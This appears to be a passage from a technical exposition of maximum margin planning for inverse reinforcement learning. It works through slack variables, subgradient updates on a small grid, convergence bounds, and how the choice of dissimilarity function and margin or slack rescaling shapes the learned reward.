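As in the earlier methods, rescaling the weights could make any lead as wide as required. In *Learning to Search*, a later and fuller account of MMP, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell therefore look for the smallest weights that meet the margins. This still maximises a margin. Suppose we look for the largest t such that weights of length at most 1 give the expert a lead of at least t·L(y) over every route y. Dividing those weights by t gives a lead of at least L(y) with weights of length at most 1/t, so the largest t corresponds to the shortest weights.

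Often no weights meet all the margins. Each demonstration therefore gets a slack variable ζ_i, an allowance for missing the margin that the learner has to pay for:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ_i β_i ζ_i^q

subject to w·f_i(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ max over y of [w·f_i(y) + L_i(y)] for every demonstration i

Here n is the number of demonstrations, y_i is the expert's route on map i, and C sets how heavily slack is penalized. The constants β_i can correct for routes of different lengths. The penalty is proportional to the slack if the exponent q is 1, and to its square if q is 2. A later section discusses whether slack describes human error well.

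The maximum covers every possible route, and there can be a great many. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, a robot that only moves right or down has about 35 billion routes from one corner to the opposite one. But finding the maximum is itself a planning problem, and any planning problem of this kind has an equivalent linear programme. That programme has a dual, a second linear programme with the same best value. The unknowns in the dual are one number v(x) for each state x, and they have to satisfy

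v(x) ≥ w·φ(x, a) + l(x, a) + Σ_x' p(x' | x, a) v(x') for every state x and action a

where φ(x, a) holds the features of taking action a in state x, l(x, a) is what that step adds to L, and p(x' | x, a) is the probability that x' comes next. (Any discount is already in these probabilities.) Numbers that satisfy all these inequalities can't be lower than the values of the best plan, since v(x) is at least as large as the result of any action followed by the best continuation. If the expert's score plus the slack is at least v(start), the margin therefore holds for every route.

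This step, which Ratliff and colleagues adapted from Taskar's work on structured prediction, turns the problem into one compact quadratic programme. The 20-by-20 grid has 760 possible moves, so 760 inequalities and one comparison at the start replace the 35 billion margins. But the compact programme is at least as hard to solve as the linear programme for planning. Specialised planners such as A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining cost to avoid searching unpromising areas, are often much faster. Ratliff and colleagues found that MMP could often quickly solve route-planning problems too large for a general solver even to represent.

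### Removing the constraints

Slack costs something, so the best solution uses exactly as much as it needs:

ζ_i = max over y of [w·f_i(y) + L_i(y)] − w·f_i(y_i)

The right-hand side is the hinge loss, the amount by which the expert misses the most demanding margin. It's never negative, because the expert's own route is one of the routes in the maximum and its dissimilarity is zero. Putting this expression in place of the slack leaves a single function to minimise, with no margin constraints:

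c(w) = (1/n) Σ_i β_i (max over y of [w·f_i(y) + L_i(y)] − w·f_i(y_i))^q + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The constant λ equals 1/C and sets how strongly the method prefers small weights. In this form, the learner can lower c(w) in small steps, as long as it can run a planner at each step. This partly answers the objection that max-margin methods need constrained optimisation, which works poorly with neural networks.

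A small hinge loss also guarantees a good imitation on the training map. Suppose ŷ is the route that the planner chooses under the learned reward, without L. Its score is at least as high as the expert's, so

hinge loss ≥ w·f(ŷ) + L(ŷ) − w·f(expert) ≥ L(ŷ)

If L counts squares and the hinge loss is 0.4, the planner's route can't include even one square that the expert didn't visit.

### The subgradient method, with one update by hand

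The function c(w) is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. It does have kinks, at weights where two routes tie for the maximum, and an ordinary gradient doesn't exist there. A subgradient is a substitute. At a kink, the method can use the slope that belongs to either of the tied routes. With q = 1 and every β_i equal to 1, each round of the algorithm has four steps:

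1. On each map, add L to the reward and run the planner. Call the resulting route y*.
2. Subtract the expert's features from the planner's, f(y*) − f(expert), average this over the maps, and add λw.
3. Multiply the result by a step size α and subtract it from w.
4. If the weights have to obey any extra conditions, move them back to where they do.

Step 1, loss-augmented planning, finds the route that violates the margin most. This is the route with the highest sum of score and dissimilarity, because the expert's score falls short of that sum by the largest amount. Ratliff and colleagues describe adding L as a handicap that makes training harder so that the learner does better once the handicap is gone. Step 4 is necessary with A*, which requires positive costs. If all features are at least zero, setting any positive reward weight to zero keeps the costs from becoming negative. The same step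 can build in prior knowledge, such as that one kind of terrain should cost at least twice as much as another. With q = 2, the algorithm also multiplies each map's difference by twice its hinge loss, so maps with large violations count for more.

As a small constructed example, a robot moves right or down across this grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Start | road | road |
| grass | grass | road |
| trees | grass | Goal |

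The expert follows the road. L is the number of squares on a route that aren't on the expert's, and the weights start at −1 for road, −1.5 for grass and −1.2 for trees. The expert's route scores −3. The table identifies each of the other five routes by its three squares between start and goal.

| Route | Required lead, L | Expert's lead before the update | Expert's lead after it |
|---|---|---|---|
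| road, grass, road | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| road, grass, grass | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| grass, grass, road | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| grass, grass, grass | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| grass, trees, grass | 3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

All the leads are positive at the start, so an ordinary planner would already return the expert's route. But every lead is smaller than the required margin. The route through the trees has the largest shortfall, 1.8. Loss-augmented planning returns that route because its score of −4.2 plus its dissimilarity of 3 gives the highest total, −1.2.

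In the order road, grass, trees, this route's features are (0, 2, 1) and the expert's are (3, 0, 0). The difference is (−3, 2, 1). With a step size of 0.1, and leaving out λw for simplicity, the new weights are

(−1, −1.5, −1.2) − 0.1 × (−3, 2, 1) = (−0.7, −1.7, −1.3)

The update lowered the cost of road and raised the costs of grass and trees. Four of the five margins now hold exactly, and the route through the trees is 0.4 short. Another step of the same size would meet that margin too. If the required lead had been 1 for every route, only the first route in the table would have fallen short at the start, and the update would not have changed the weight on trees.

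The smallest weights that meet all five margins are about (0.64, −0.43, −0.21). The positive weight on road does no harm here because every route has three squares. The weights penalise grass twice as heavily as trees because the route that is hardest to beat crosses two squares of grass and one of trees. The expert avoided both and showed no preference between them, so the ratio comes from the preference for small weights rather than from the expert's behaviour. On a new map, a planner with these weights would choose a route through trees rather than one over grass. This matters more in MMP than in the 2004 algorithm because MMP is meant to produce rewards for new maps.

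### Convergence

The term (λ/2)‖w‖² makes c(w) curve upwards at least as steeply as a parabola in every direction, so there is exactly one best w, written w_min below. Ratliff and colleagues show that with a constant step size α of at most 1/λ, and subgradients no longer than G in a region around the minimum, the weights after t rounds satisfy

‖w_t − w_min‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)^t ‖w_0 − w_min‖² + αG²/λ

The first term shrinks by the same factor in every round, while the second stays constant. The weights therefore get close to the best weights quickly but may then hover around them, at a distance of up to G√(α/λ). A smaller step size reduces this distance but slows the approach. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the weights converge to the best weights, but more slowly.

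*(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) compared the subgradient method with a general solver on a different problem, labeling points from a laser scan as buildings, trees or shrubbery. An earlier team had used the commercial solver CPLEX, whose memory needs limited training to about 30,000 of the 20 million points. On that smaller set, the subgradient method took about 65 minutes to pass the best result from CPLEX, the same time the earlier team had reported for the solver. A refined version took about 15 minutes. The plain method wasn't faster here, but its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of training points, so it could train on much larger sets.

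### Learning from one map after another

In the online setting, the learner meets a new map in each round, plans a route with its current weights, and only then sees the expert's route. It pays L for the route it planned, and updates its weights. Ratliff and colleagues assume that the features in each state have length at most 1, and that some weight vector w* would, in hindsight, have met every margin on every map. For n maps, they state that

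total dissimilarity ≤ (1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w*‖²

The best λ is √(1 + ln n)/(‖w*‖√n), which requires knowing n and the length of w* in advance. Substituting it into the formula gives a bound of 2‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The paper gives half this value, apparently by mistake, but the growth rate is the same. If w* has length 5, the bound on average dissimilarity per map is about 0.89 over 1,000 maps and about 0.11 over 100,000.

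A single set of weights is unlikely to meet every margin on real demonstrations. In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues dropped the assumption that such weights exist by adding the total hinge loss of the best weights, w*, to the bound. If w* misses the margins by an average of 0.5 per map, the bound on the learner's dissimilarity also levels off at about 0.5 per map.

The online result is also the paper's main theoretical argument for scaling the margin. "Maximum Margin Planning" notes that without a larger margin for dissimilar routes, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the domain. The paper doesn't explain why, but the inequality for the hinge loss suggests a reason. If the expert's route must beat every wrong route by a fixed margin of 1, the hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the planner picks a wrong route, so it limits the number of wrong routes but not how far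 each one differs from the expert's. A wrong route may differ by one square or several hundred, so a bound on total dissimilarity would have to assume the largest possible difference for each. That difference grows with the size of the map because larger maps have longer routes.

However, larger margins can require larger weights, and the bound grows with ‖w*‖. In the small grid, the increase is modest. The shortest weights that meet the scaled margins have length 0.80, compared with 0.71 for a required lead of 1 over every route.

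Ratliff and colleagues tested scaling directly on handwritten words. They trained three versions of the learner on 600 examples and tested them on 5,500, rotating the examples ten times. The first version had a margin that grew with the number of wrong letters, the second had a fixed margin of 1, and the third had no margin. The version with the scaled margin made noticeably fewer errors on the test words, the one without a margin overfitted quickly, and the one with the fixed margin came in between. This supports the theory, but letters in a word are a simpler structure than routes on a map, and Ratliff and colleagues didn't run the same comparison on planning.

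The 2007 paper also bounds the expected dissimilarity on new examples, assuming that all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the weights from all T rounds has an expected dissimilarity no larger than the average hinge loss during training plus √((2/T) log(1/δ)). The number of labels or squares to predict doesn't appear in this bound, whereas most earlier bounds included its logarithm. The assumption of a single distribution is a strong one for a robot, which may have to cross terrain unlike anything in the demonstrations.

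### Roads, trees and laser maps

The 2006 experiments used A* on grids where the robot could move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Ratliff and colleagues squared the slack and corrected for the length of each route.

In *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues first tested whether a planner could learn two different behaviours from the same map. The features came from a single satellite image, with its colours sorted into five classes and smoothed copies added to show what was nearby. One demonstrated route followed a road, and the other quickly left the road and continued to its goal under the cover of trees. After training on just one of these routes, the planner produced the same kind of route in a part of the image that it hadn't trained on.

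The learner could learn from one route partly because it had only a small set of colour features to weigh, and because a single demonstration is evidence against every other route between the same two points. The results are pictures of two successful cases, so they show that the method can learn opposite behaviours from the same features, but not how often it does.

The second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter flight, including the height, reflectivity and local shape of the ground. On parts of the map outside the training data, the learned routes often matched the expert's closely, and even where they differed, they kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. The routes from loss-augmented planning were generally worse than the final ones. This is expected, because the added L favors routes that differ from the expert's, and a planner trained to do well despite L should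 do better without it.

Ratliff and colleagues compared MMP with two other learning methods on the laser data. One was a classifier that predicted the robot's next move from the features of its current square and the distance and direction to the goal. It predicted 70% to 85% of the moves correctly, but its routes were poor. Errors add up along a route. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would get twenty moves in a row right only about 4% of the time. And after a wrong move, the classifier has no planned route to the goal.

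The other comparison was with costs a person had labelled by hand. The trainer marked regions as low, medium or high cost, knew how the planner worked, could revise the labels after seeing the results, and had already seen MMP's learned cost maps. The hand-labelled maps looked right, but the routes they produced were significantly worse than MMP's. A likely reason is that the planner's choices depend on the ratios between costs. If a detour by road is four times as long as a shortcut over grass, the planner takes the road only if grass costs more than four times as much per square. Someone labelling by eye can easily rank road and grass correctly but get the ratio wrong.

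The difference was measured by the dissimilarity L on held-out data. MMP trains for this measure and the other two methods don't, which gives it some advantage. But the hand-labelling was based on far more information, and the pictures also show the classifier's poor routes. The experiments provide good evidence for learning costs through the planner. They provide little evidence about the scaled margin in particular, or about how MMP compares with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, because they included neither a fixed margin nor that algorithm.

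### Imitation without a true reward

Ratliff and colleagues did compare MMP with feature matching in theory. They describe feature matching as suited to an expert who acts nearly optimally in the same decision process as the learner, and whose features the learner can match. They regard these as strong assumptions. MMP is meant only to reproduce the expert's behaviour and makes no assumption about whether a true reward exists. The learned reward serves to make the planner produce the right routes.

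Ratliff and colleagues argue in *Learning to Search* that on real problems almost no optimal policy has exactly the expert's features, because people rarely act optimally and the robot's model simplifies the world they act in. The 2004 algorithm therefore has to mix policies, and infinitely many mixtures may match the features while behaving very differently. MMP returns a single route, which is easier to inspect and to trust on a vehicle.

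A single route can be a disadvantage when the expert varies. Suppose the policies are the three from the previous section, with features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the expert chooses (1, 0) in one demonstration and (0, 1) in another on the same map. Let every policy other than the demonstrated one have a dissimilarity of 1. The hinge loss is then at least 1 − (w₁ − w₂) for the first demonstration and at least 1 + (w₁ − w₂) for the second, so the average is at least 1 whatever the weights are. Zero weights achieve this average, and MMP selects them because it prefers small weights. It therefore learns nothing from these two demonstrations, and the idle policy (0, 0) scores the same as the other two. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would match the expert exactly by mixing (1, 0) and (0, 1) evenly. Demonstrations on other maps could help MMP, but only if they show what the two choices have in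 common.

MMP also lacks the 2004 algorithm's guarantee that the learner's value would be close to the expert's under the unknown true reward. Its guarantees concern L, which the designer writes. If L only counts the squares where the learner is off the expert's route, a square of harmless gravel counts as much as a square of ditch. Ratliff and colleagues suggest making L larger for especially bad choices, so that the method keeps a large margin from them. The designer no longer has to write the whole reward by hand, but still has to specify which mistakes matter most.

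## How the choice of dissimilarity function distorts the learned reward

Different choices of the dissimilarity function L can turn the same demonstration into different rewards.

### Four ways to measure a departure

If the dissimilarity function only counts the squares that the expert didn't visit, a square next to the expert's route adds as much to the total as one on the far side of the map.

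The smoothed count removes that oddity. In one version from *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues let each square s on a route contribute

1 − exp(−d(s)²/σ²)

where d(s) is the distance from s to the nearest square on the expert's route, and σ sets how quickly the amount rises. (The paper leaves out the minus sign inside the exponential, apparently by mistake.) With σ equal to two squares, a square next to the expert's route adds 0.22 and one five squares away adds almost 1. People who draw routes by hand wobble a little, and this L treats a wobble as a small matter. Ratliff and colleagues give no figures for the improvement they saw from smoothing in 2006.

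For general decision processes, Ratliff and colleagues also suggest penalising actions that differ from the expert's in states the expert reaches. A robot that takes one wrong turn and never returns to the expert's path is then penalised only for the turn, whereas the state count also penalises it for every square afterwards.

A fourth, unlisted option is the distance between the two policies' feature expectations, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces. A departure from the expert's route adds to this distance only if the robot collects different features on the way.

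The 3-by-3 grid from the previous section shows how much the choice of L matters. The expert followed the road and avoided grass and trees. Only two of the five alternative routes affect the result, and the table gives the margin that each L requires between the expert's route and each of these two. The smoothed count uses a σ of two squares. The last column gives the smallest weights that meet all the margins.

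| Choice of L | Required lead over road, grass, road | Required lead over grass, trees, grass | Weights for road, grass, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the expert didn't visit | 1 | 3 | (0.64, −0.43, −0.21) |
| Smoothed count | 0.22 | 1.07 | (0.23, −0.15, −0.08) |
| Differing actions | 1 | 1 | (0.50, −0.50, 0) |
| Distance between features | 1.41 | 3.74 | (0.78, −0.64, −0.14) |

All four rewards reproduce the expert's route on this grid, but they differ in how many squares of trees are as bad as one square of grass. The number is two under both counts and between four and five under the distance between features. If L counts differing actions, trees carry no penalty. The demonstration contains no evidence about this ratio, so L and the preference for small weights determine it.

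### Scale and shape

The two counts in the table lead to the same reward apart from its size. This raises the question of whether the size of L matters in itself. Let H(w) be the hinge loss on one map. Multiplying every value of L by a constant c changes the hinge loss to

max over y of [w·f(y) + cL(y)] − w·f(expert) = c·H(w/c)

Now write u for w/c. With slack penalised linearly, the function to minimise becomes

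c·H(u) + (λ/2)c²‖u‖² = c·[H(u) + (cλ/2)‖u‖²]

The factor c in front of the bracket doesn't move the minimum. Inside the bracket is the original problem with λ multiplied by c. With squared slack, the function is

c²·H(u)² + (λ/2)c²‖u‖² = c²·[H(u)² + (λ/2)‖u‖²]

and the bracket holds exactly the original problem. The best u stays the same, so the best w is just c times longer, and a planner returns the same routes for it. Averaging over several maps changes nothing in either argument.

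Suppose each of two maps has an expert route and one alternative. On the first map, the expert's route has 1 more unit of feature 1 than the alternative, and on the second it has 0.5 more units of feature 2. Both alternatives have the same dissimilarity, and λ is 0.05. With linear slack, MMP returns the weights (1, 2) if the dissimilarity is 1 and (10, 5) if it is 10, so feature 1 replaces feature 2 as the one with the larger weight. Keeping the dissimilarity at 1 and raising λ to 0.5 gives (1, 0.5), which is (10, 5) divided by ten. With squared slack and λ at 0.05, the weights are (0.95, 1.67) for a dissimilarity of 1 and (9.5, 16.7) for 10, so their ratio stays the same.

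The designer therefore doesn't need to tune the scale of L separately. Under squared slack it has no effect on the routes, and under linear slack changing it is equivalent to changing λ, which the designer has to tune anyway, usually by checking performance on maps held out from training. The shape of L, meaning how large it is for one route compared with another, does need a separate choice, because no value of λ can turn a count of states into a count of differing actions.

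### The parallel street

A dissimilarity function does the most damage when it gives a high value to a route that is just as good as the expert's. A constructed example has two features and three routes: the expert's route, a detour that leaves it for a single square, and a parallel street that has exactly the same features but shares no square with it between start and goal. The dissimilarity L counts the squares on a route that the expert didn't visit, and the current weights are (0, 10).

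| Route | Features | Score | L | Score plus L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Parallel street | (1, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

These weights are wrong because an ordinary planner would take the detour, which beats the expert's route by 1. But loss-augmented planning returns the parallel street, because its total of 10 is the highest. The update then subtracts the expert's features from those of the parallel street, which gives (0, 0). Only the term λw is left, and it shrinks the weights toward zero by the same proportion in every round. Their direction doesn't change, so the detour stays ahead of the expert's route.

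The hinge loss on this map is the larger of 10 and 1 + 0.1(w₂ − w₁), so it is never below 10. Zero weights reach 10 and have the smallest norm, so they are the exact solution for every positive λ, and a longer run or a different starting point wouldn't help.

The expert's choice to pass up the detour suggests that feature 1 is worth more than feature 2. If the parallel street were closed, the smallest weights that meet the remaining margin would be (5, −5), and the expert's route would outscore the detour by 1. When the street is open, the learned weights no longer reflect this difference between the features, even though the expert has no reason to prefer or avoid that street.

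The same thing happens on any single map where the most dissimilar route has the same features as the expert's. The hinge loss can't fall below that route's L, and zero weights already achieve this value. Counting differing actions would also make zero weights the solution in the example, because the detour and the parallel street each leave the expert's route once and so would both have a dissimilarity of 1.

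Ties of this kind are common on grid maps. On a uniform field of 20 by 20 squares, all 35 billion routes that go only right or down have identical features. Smoothed features like those in the 2006 experiments make an exact tie between two real streets unlikely. When the learner trains on many maps, a map with an exact tie does limited harm, because it adds a constant to the total and the other maps determine the weights.

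Near ties are worse, because they do produce a gradient. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the parallel street has features (1.01, 0), so the expert overlooked a street that is 1% better. With linear slack and λ = 0.02, MMP aims to score the expert's route 10 higher than this street and learns the weights (−0.5, 0), which penalise feature 1. A planner with these weights takes the detour, the worst of the three routes under the true reward. A far smaller λ would make the expert's route score highest, but only with weights around (−1,000, −1,010), which still penalise the one feature the expert cares about.

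### Which departures are harmless?

A safe L would be small for every route that differs from the expert's but is equally good. Ideally, L(y) would be how much worse route y is than the expert's under the true reward, w*·f(expert) − w*·f(y), which is 0 for an exact tie like the parallel street. But computing this requires knowing the true reward, which is what the method is trying to learn.

Substituting the current weights for the true ones is still circular, because the margin condition would then require the expert's lead over a route to be at least as large as itself. Any weights under which the expert is optimal satisfy this condition, including all-zero weights.

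The distance between feature expectations gets the example right. It assigns 0 to the parallel street and 0.14 to the detour, and the smallest weights that meet the margins are (0.71, −0.71). Under a linear reward, routes with equal features are equally good, and this L never demands a margin between them. (The incenter method, which the next section covers, scales its margins in a similar way.)

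However, this L can still be too large. If the expert values both features equally, the detour is exactly as good as the expert's route, so a safe L would be 0 for it too. Whether the expert does depends on the weights the learner is trying to find. The distance also misses any difference that the features don't measure.

A distance between feature totals is also hard to plan with, because it isn't a sum of amounts for each step and so an ordinary planner can't add it to the reward. The learner can avoid this problem by using the largest difference in any single feature as the dissimilarity. With k features, it can then run the planner 2k times, each time adding 1 to one weight or subtracting 1 from it, and keep the plan with the highest sum of reward and dissimilarity. This is practical for fifteen features but slow for a thousand.

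Sometimes the designer knows from the task which departures from an example are harmless. *Learning to Search* describes a three-fingered robot hand that learned grasps from a person's examples. Because the hand is symmetric, very different joint settings can produce almost the same grasp. Ratliff and colleagues therefore defined L by matching the fingertips of the two grasps in whichever order brings them closest together, so that a mirrored grasp has a low dissimilarity. They tested the learner on ten objects, each time holding out one of their 23 examples and training on the rest, and report that it typically generalised well. They don't report results for a plain distance between joint settings, so we don't know how much difference this L made.

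One approach for routes relaxes the demonstration itself. It replaces the expert's route with the lowest-cost route within a corridor around it, and the learner compares all other routes with that one. This makes the objective non-convex, but the solutions were reportedly satisfactory as long as training used more than a few examples. On validation routes for an outdoor vehicle, corridors improved performance unless they were too wide. This is the most direct evidence from planning that treating small deviations from the demonstration as errors harms the result.

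A corridor a few squares wide doesn't reach the next street. Ratliff and colleagues mention that an expert who sees two equally desirable behaviours could mark several separate corridors. In the example, the second street would also need a dissimilarity of 0, since otherwise the loss-augmented search would still return it, with a total of 10. A person who knows the streets are equivalent can mark the second one, but is then supplying part of the reward by hand.

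### Margin rescaling and slack rescaling

Tsochantaridis and colleagues call MMP's way of using L margin rescaling. In their alternative, slack rescaling, the required lead is always 1 and L multiplies any shortfall. If m(y) is the expert's lead over route y, the two penalties are

margin rescaling: max over y of [L(y) − m(y)]

slack rescaling: max over y of L(y)·[1 − m(y)], or 0 if this is negative

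Like MMP's hinge loss, the slack-rescaled penalty is at least as large as the dissimilarity of the planner's route. The two penalties differ on routes that the expert already beats comfortably. If a route has L = 100 and the expert leads it by 50, margin rescaling gives a violation of 50, while slack rescaling gives none because the lead exceeds the required margin of 1.

A second route has L = 1 and beats the expert by 0.5. The planner returns this route, so here the reward needs correcting. Its violation is 1.5 under both penalties. Slack rescaling works on it immediately, while margin rescaling works on the route with L = 100. Tsochantaridis and colleagues make the point with probabilities. If an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score, a rival that trails by 50 is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than the correct answer, so working on it is wasted effort.

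*Learning to Search* contains a possible example of this distortion. Ratliff and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to choose its next foothold from 961 candidates. They set L to half the squared distance from the expert's foothold, divided by a constant, so the expert's foothold had to beat a candidate twice as far away by four times the margin. This worked with a version of MMP that learns the logarithm of the cost and can produce very large differences between candidates. In earlier experiments without the logarithm, the learner generalised well only if L stayed between 0 and 1. Capping L limits the margin required for distant candidates, but they didn't test whether that was why it helped.

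Tsochantaridis and colleagues list a second advantage of slack rescaling. If L is multiplied by c, multiplying λ by c restores exactly the same weights. Under margin rescaling, λ must instead be divided by c, and the weights keep their direction but become c times longer. This advantage is slight for planning, because longer weights produce the same routes.

Slack rescaling doesn't fix the problem with the parallel street. The expert's lead over that street is 0 whatever the weights are, so its penalty is always 10 × (1 − 0) = 10. The detour's penalty at the weights (0, 10) is only 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The parallel street therefore has the larger penalty again, its features cancel against the expert's, and the weights shrink to zero. Slack rescaling ignores routes that the expert already beats by 1, but the expert can never beat a route with identical features. Slack rescaling also makes the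 near tie worse in one respect, because it multiplies the 1% difference in features by ten. The weights come out as (−5, 0), and the detour wins by 0.5 rather than 0.05.

### What slack rescaling costs, and what it gains

To find the worst violator under margin rescaling, a planner only has to add the amount L assigns to each square to that square's reward. Slack rescaling multiplies two totals for the whole route, so the effect of adding a square depends on all the others. *Learning latent variable structured prediction models with Gaussian perturbations* (2018) gives this harder search as the reason slack rescaling has been less popular despite its theoretical advantages.

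When L has only a few possible values, Tsochantaridis and colleagues suggest finding the best answer for each value separately and then comparing those answers. A route planner could do this by including the number of departures so far in the state, so that square 12 after three departures and square 12 after four are different states. On the 20-by-20 grid with moves only to the right and down, L ranges from 0 to 37, so 400 states become at most 15,200. The method becomes impractical on a map with millions of squares, or with a smoothed L that can take any value.

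The number of searches may rise too. Tsochantaridis and colleagues solve the problem by repeatedly finding the worst violator, adding its constraint to a working set and solving again, until no constraint is violated by more than a tolerance ε. If L_max is the largest dissimilarity, R the largest difference in features between a correct answer and an alternative, and n the number of examples, their bounds for linear slack on the size of the working set are

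margin rescaling: max(2nL_max/ε, 8C·L_max·R²/ε²)

slack rescaling: max(2nL_max/ε, 8C·L_max³·R²/ε²)

For L_max = 100, the last term is 10,000 times larger under slack rescaling. These are worst cases, and Tsochantaridis and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods in their own experiment. The learner had to mark names in 300 sentences of Spanish news. The squared-slack versions used 2,626 constraints for slack rescaling and 2,628 for margin rescaling. The test error was 5.1% for both, and also for a version with a fixed margin and no L. The researchers explain the tie by noting that most of the label sequences that shaped the solution had only one wrong label. The methods coincide when L = 1, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks where L varies widely, such as planning.

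Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the search requires. Sarawagi and Gupta, in *Accurate Max-Margin Training for Structured Output Spaces*, replace the exact search with an approximation and report that slack rescaling remains more accurate than margin rescaling. They also argue that neither kind of scaling fully separates the correct answer from its rivals, and propose a different way of generating violators.

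Another approach is to run the margin-rescaled search several times, multiplying L by a different constant each time. *Efficient Structured Surrogate Loss and Regularization in Structured Prediction* (2018) studies how few such runs are enough. This approach can't always find the route that slack rescaling needs. Suppose three routes have dissimilarities of 10, 1 and 5, and fall short of a lead of 1 by 1, 10 and 5. The products are 10, 10 and 25, so slack rescaling needs the third route, which has the largest product. With L multiplied by k, the margin-rescaled search compares 10k + 1, k + 10 and 5k + 5. The third is larger than the first only if k is below 0.8, and larger than the second only if k is above 1.25. No k satisfies both conditions, so the search never returns the third route.

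*Fast and Scalable Structural SVM with Slack Rescaling* (2015) proves that a margin-rescaled search alone can't always find the worst violator, and gives an exact algorithm that uses a slightly modified search, which is typically as easy to implement. The paper reports training about ten times faster than with earlier slack-rescaling methods. This removes much of the computational objection to slack rescaling, but the case for using it in route planning still rests on theory and on results from other prediction tasks.

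### Minimising the dissimilarity directly

Both kinds of rescaling minimise an upper bound on L instead of L itself. *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control* (Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues, 2015) minimises L directly. Its learner picks weights, plans with them, measures how far the result is from the demonstration, and adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. This amounts to reinforcement learning that tunes the weights, with similarity to the expert as the reward.

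An ordinary gradient is no use here because a small change in the weights usually leaves the planned route, and therefore L, unchanged, until the planner switches to another route. Doerr and colleagues instead use covariance matrix adaptation, a search method that tries a random batch of weight vectors, shifts towards the ones that did best, and repeats. Their method lacks the guarantee of a single best solution that MMP gets from convexity.

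In return, L no longer has to be a sum over steps, because the learner only evaluates it on finished plans and the planner never has to optimise it. A distance between feature expectations is therefore as easy to use as a count. The method also suits robots for which exact planning is infeasible and demonstrations are noisy or incomplete. Doerr and colleagues aimed the method at humanoid robots, and demonstrated it on preferences about the shape of a movement and on reaching for an object while getting a good grasp.

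But direct minimisation depends on L even more than MMP does. In the parallel-street example, any weights with w₁ above w₂ make the expert's route and the parallel street tie for best. If the planner breaks the tie at random, the average dissimilarity is 5. Weights with w₂ above w₁ always produce the detour, whose dissimilarity is 1. With the state count as L, direct minimisation therefore selects the wrong reward, while MMP learns nothing.

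Another option is to measure mistakes by the true reward instead of L. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, point out that the 2006 bound for learning from one map after another concerns prediction error. They instead bound the learner's regret, the extra cost of its decisions under the expert's unknown cost function. Taking the parallel street would add no regret. With d features and T rounds, their algorithm's total regret grows at most in proportion to d⁴ ln T. This result relies on the strong assumption that the expert chooses an exactly optimal action every time.

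Besbes and colleagues can avoid L because they start from the set of all cost functions consistent with the expert's choices. In the example, the parallel street gives the condition 0 ≥ 0, which excludes nothing, and the detour gives w₁ ≥ w₂. Half of all possible weight vectors satisfy that condition, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing one.

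## Is the largest margin the right rule for choosing a reward? Rival rules since 2007

A demonstration narrows the expert's reward down to a set of candidates, and max-margin IRL picks the one under which the expert's behaviour outscores the alternatives by the most. The demonstration provides no evidence for preferring that candidate. People don't form preferences to make their own behaviour stand out, and many choices are close calls. A driver may take one of two roads home because it is slightly quieter. If the driver always takes the quieter road, a reward that scores it far above the other explains the choice no better than one that scores it slightly higher.

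### Units change the answer

The largest margin also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the expert's route has only one alternative and has one more unit of each of two features than that alternative, and the required margin is 1. The smallest weights that meet this margin are (0.5, 0.5), so one unit of the first feature is worth one unit of the second.

Now someone records the second feature in millimetres instead of centimetres. The difference becomes (1, 10), and the smallest weights become (1, 10)/101, or about (0.01, 0.1). A millimetre of the second feature is now worth ten units of the first, so a centimetre is worth a hundred. Before the change, a centimetre was worth one unit, although the expert and both routes have stayed the same.

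Penalising the sum of the absolute weights doesn't remove the effect of the recorded units. With the difference (1, 1), every split of the weight between the two features has the same penalty, but with (1, 10) all the weight goes to the second feature. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation does remove the effect, but the trade-off then depends on how much each feature happens to vary on the training maps.

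Neu and Szepesvári make a similar complaint about Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first released in 2007). Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0, 1) and the learned policy's are (−0.1, 1). If the true weights are equal, the policy achieves 90% of the expert's value. If the first weight is 100 times the second, the policy's value is −9 times the expert's, even though its feature expectations are within 0.1 of the expert's. The 2004 guarantee still holds, because it limits the absolute loss for weight vectors of length at most 1. With weights of about 1 and 0.01, the loss is 0.1, as guaranteed, but the expert's value is only 0.01.

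Their own method adjusts the reward until a softened version of the reward's optimal policy chooses each action about as often as the expert does. It uses a "natural gradient", which measures the size of each step by how much the policy changes rather than how much the weights change, so the units do not affect its path. They compared it with the 2004 max-margin algorithm on a 10-by-10 grid with five features, using ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state.

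| Features given to the learner | Natural gradient | Max margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Mixed together by a random matrix | 0.000 | 0.070 |
| With random noise added | 0.016 | 0.247 |

The experiment is less convincing than the algebra. The mixing changed only how the features describe the grid, since the true reward was still a weighted sum of them, but the rise from 0.047 to 0.070 is small next to the deviation of 0.148 that Neu and Szepesvári report for the max-margin algorithm on the original features. Noise did far more damage, but it also removed information, so that row doesn't isolate the effect of changing units. The error measure favours Neu and Szepesvári's method, which minimises nearly the same quantity, while the max-margin algorithm had the advantage of being scored on its best policy from 100 rounds.

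### A game against the worst reward

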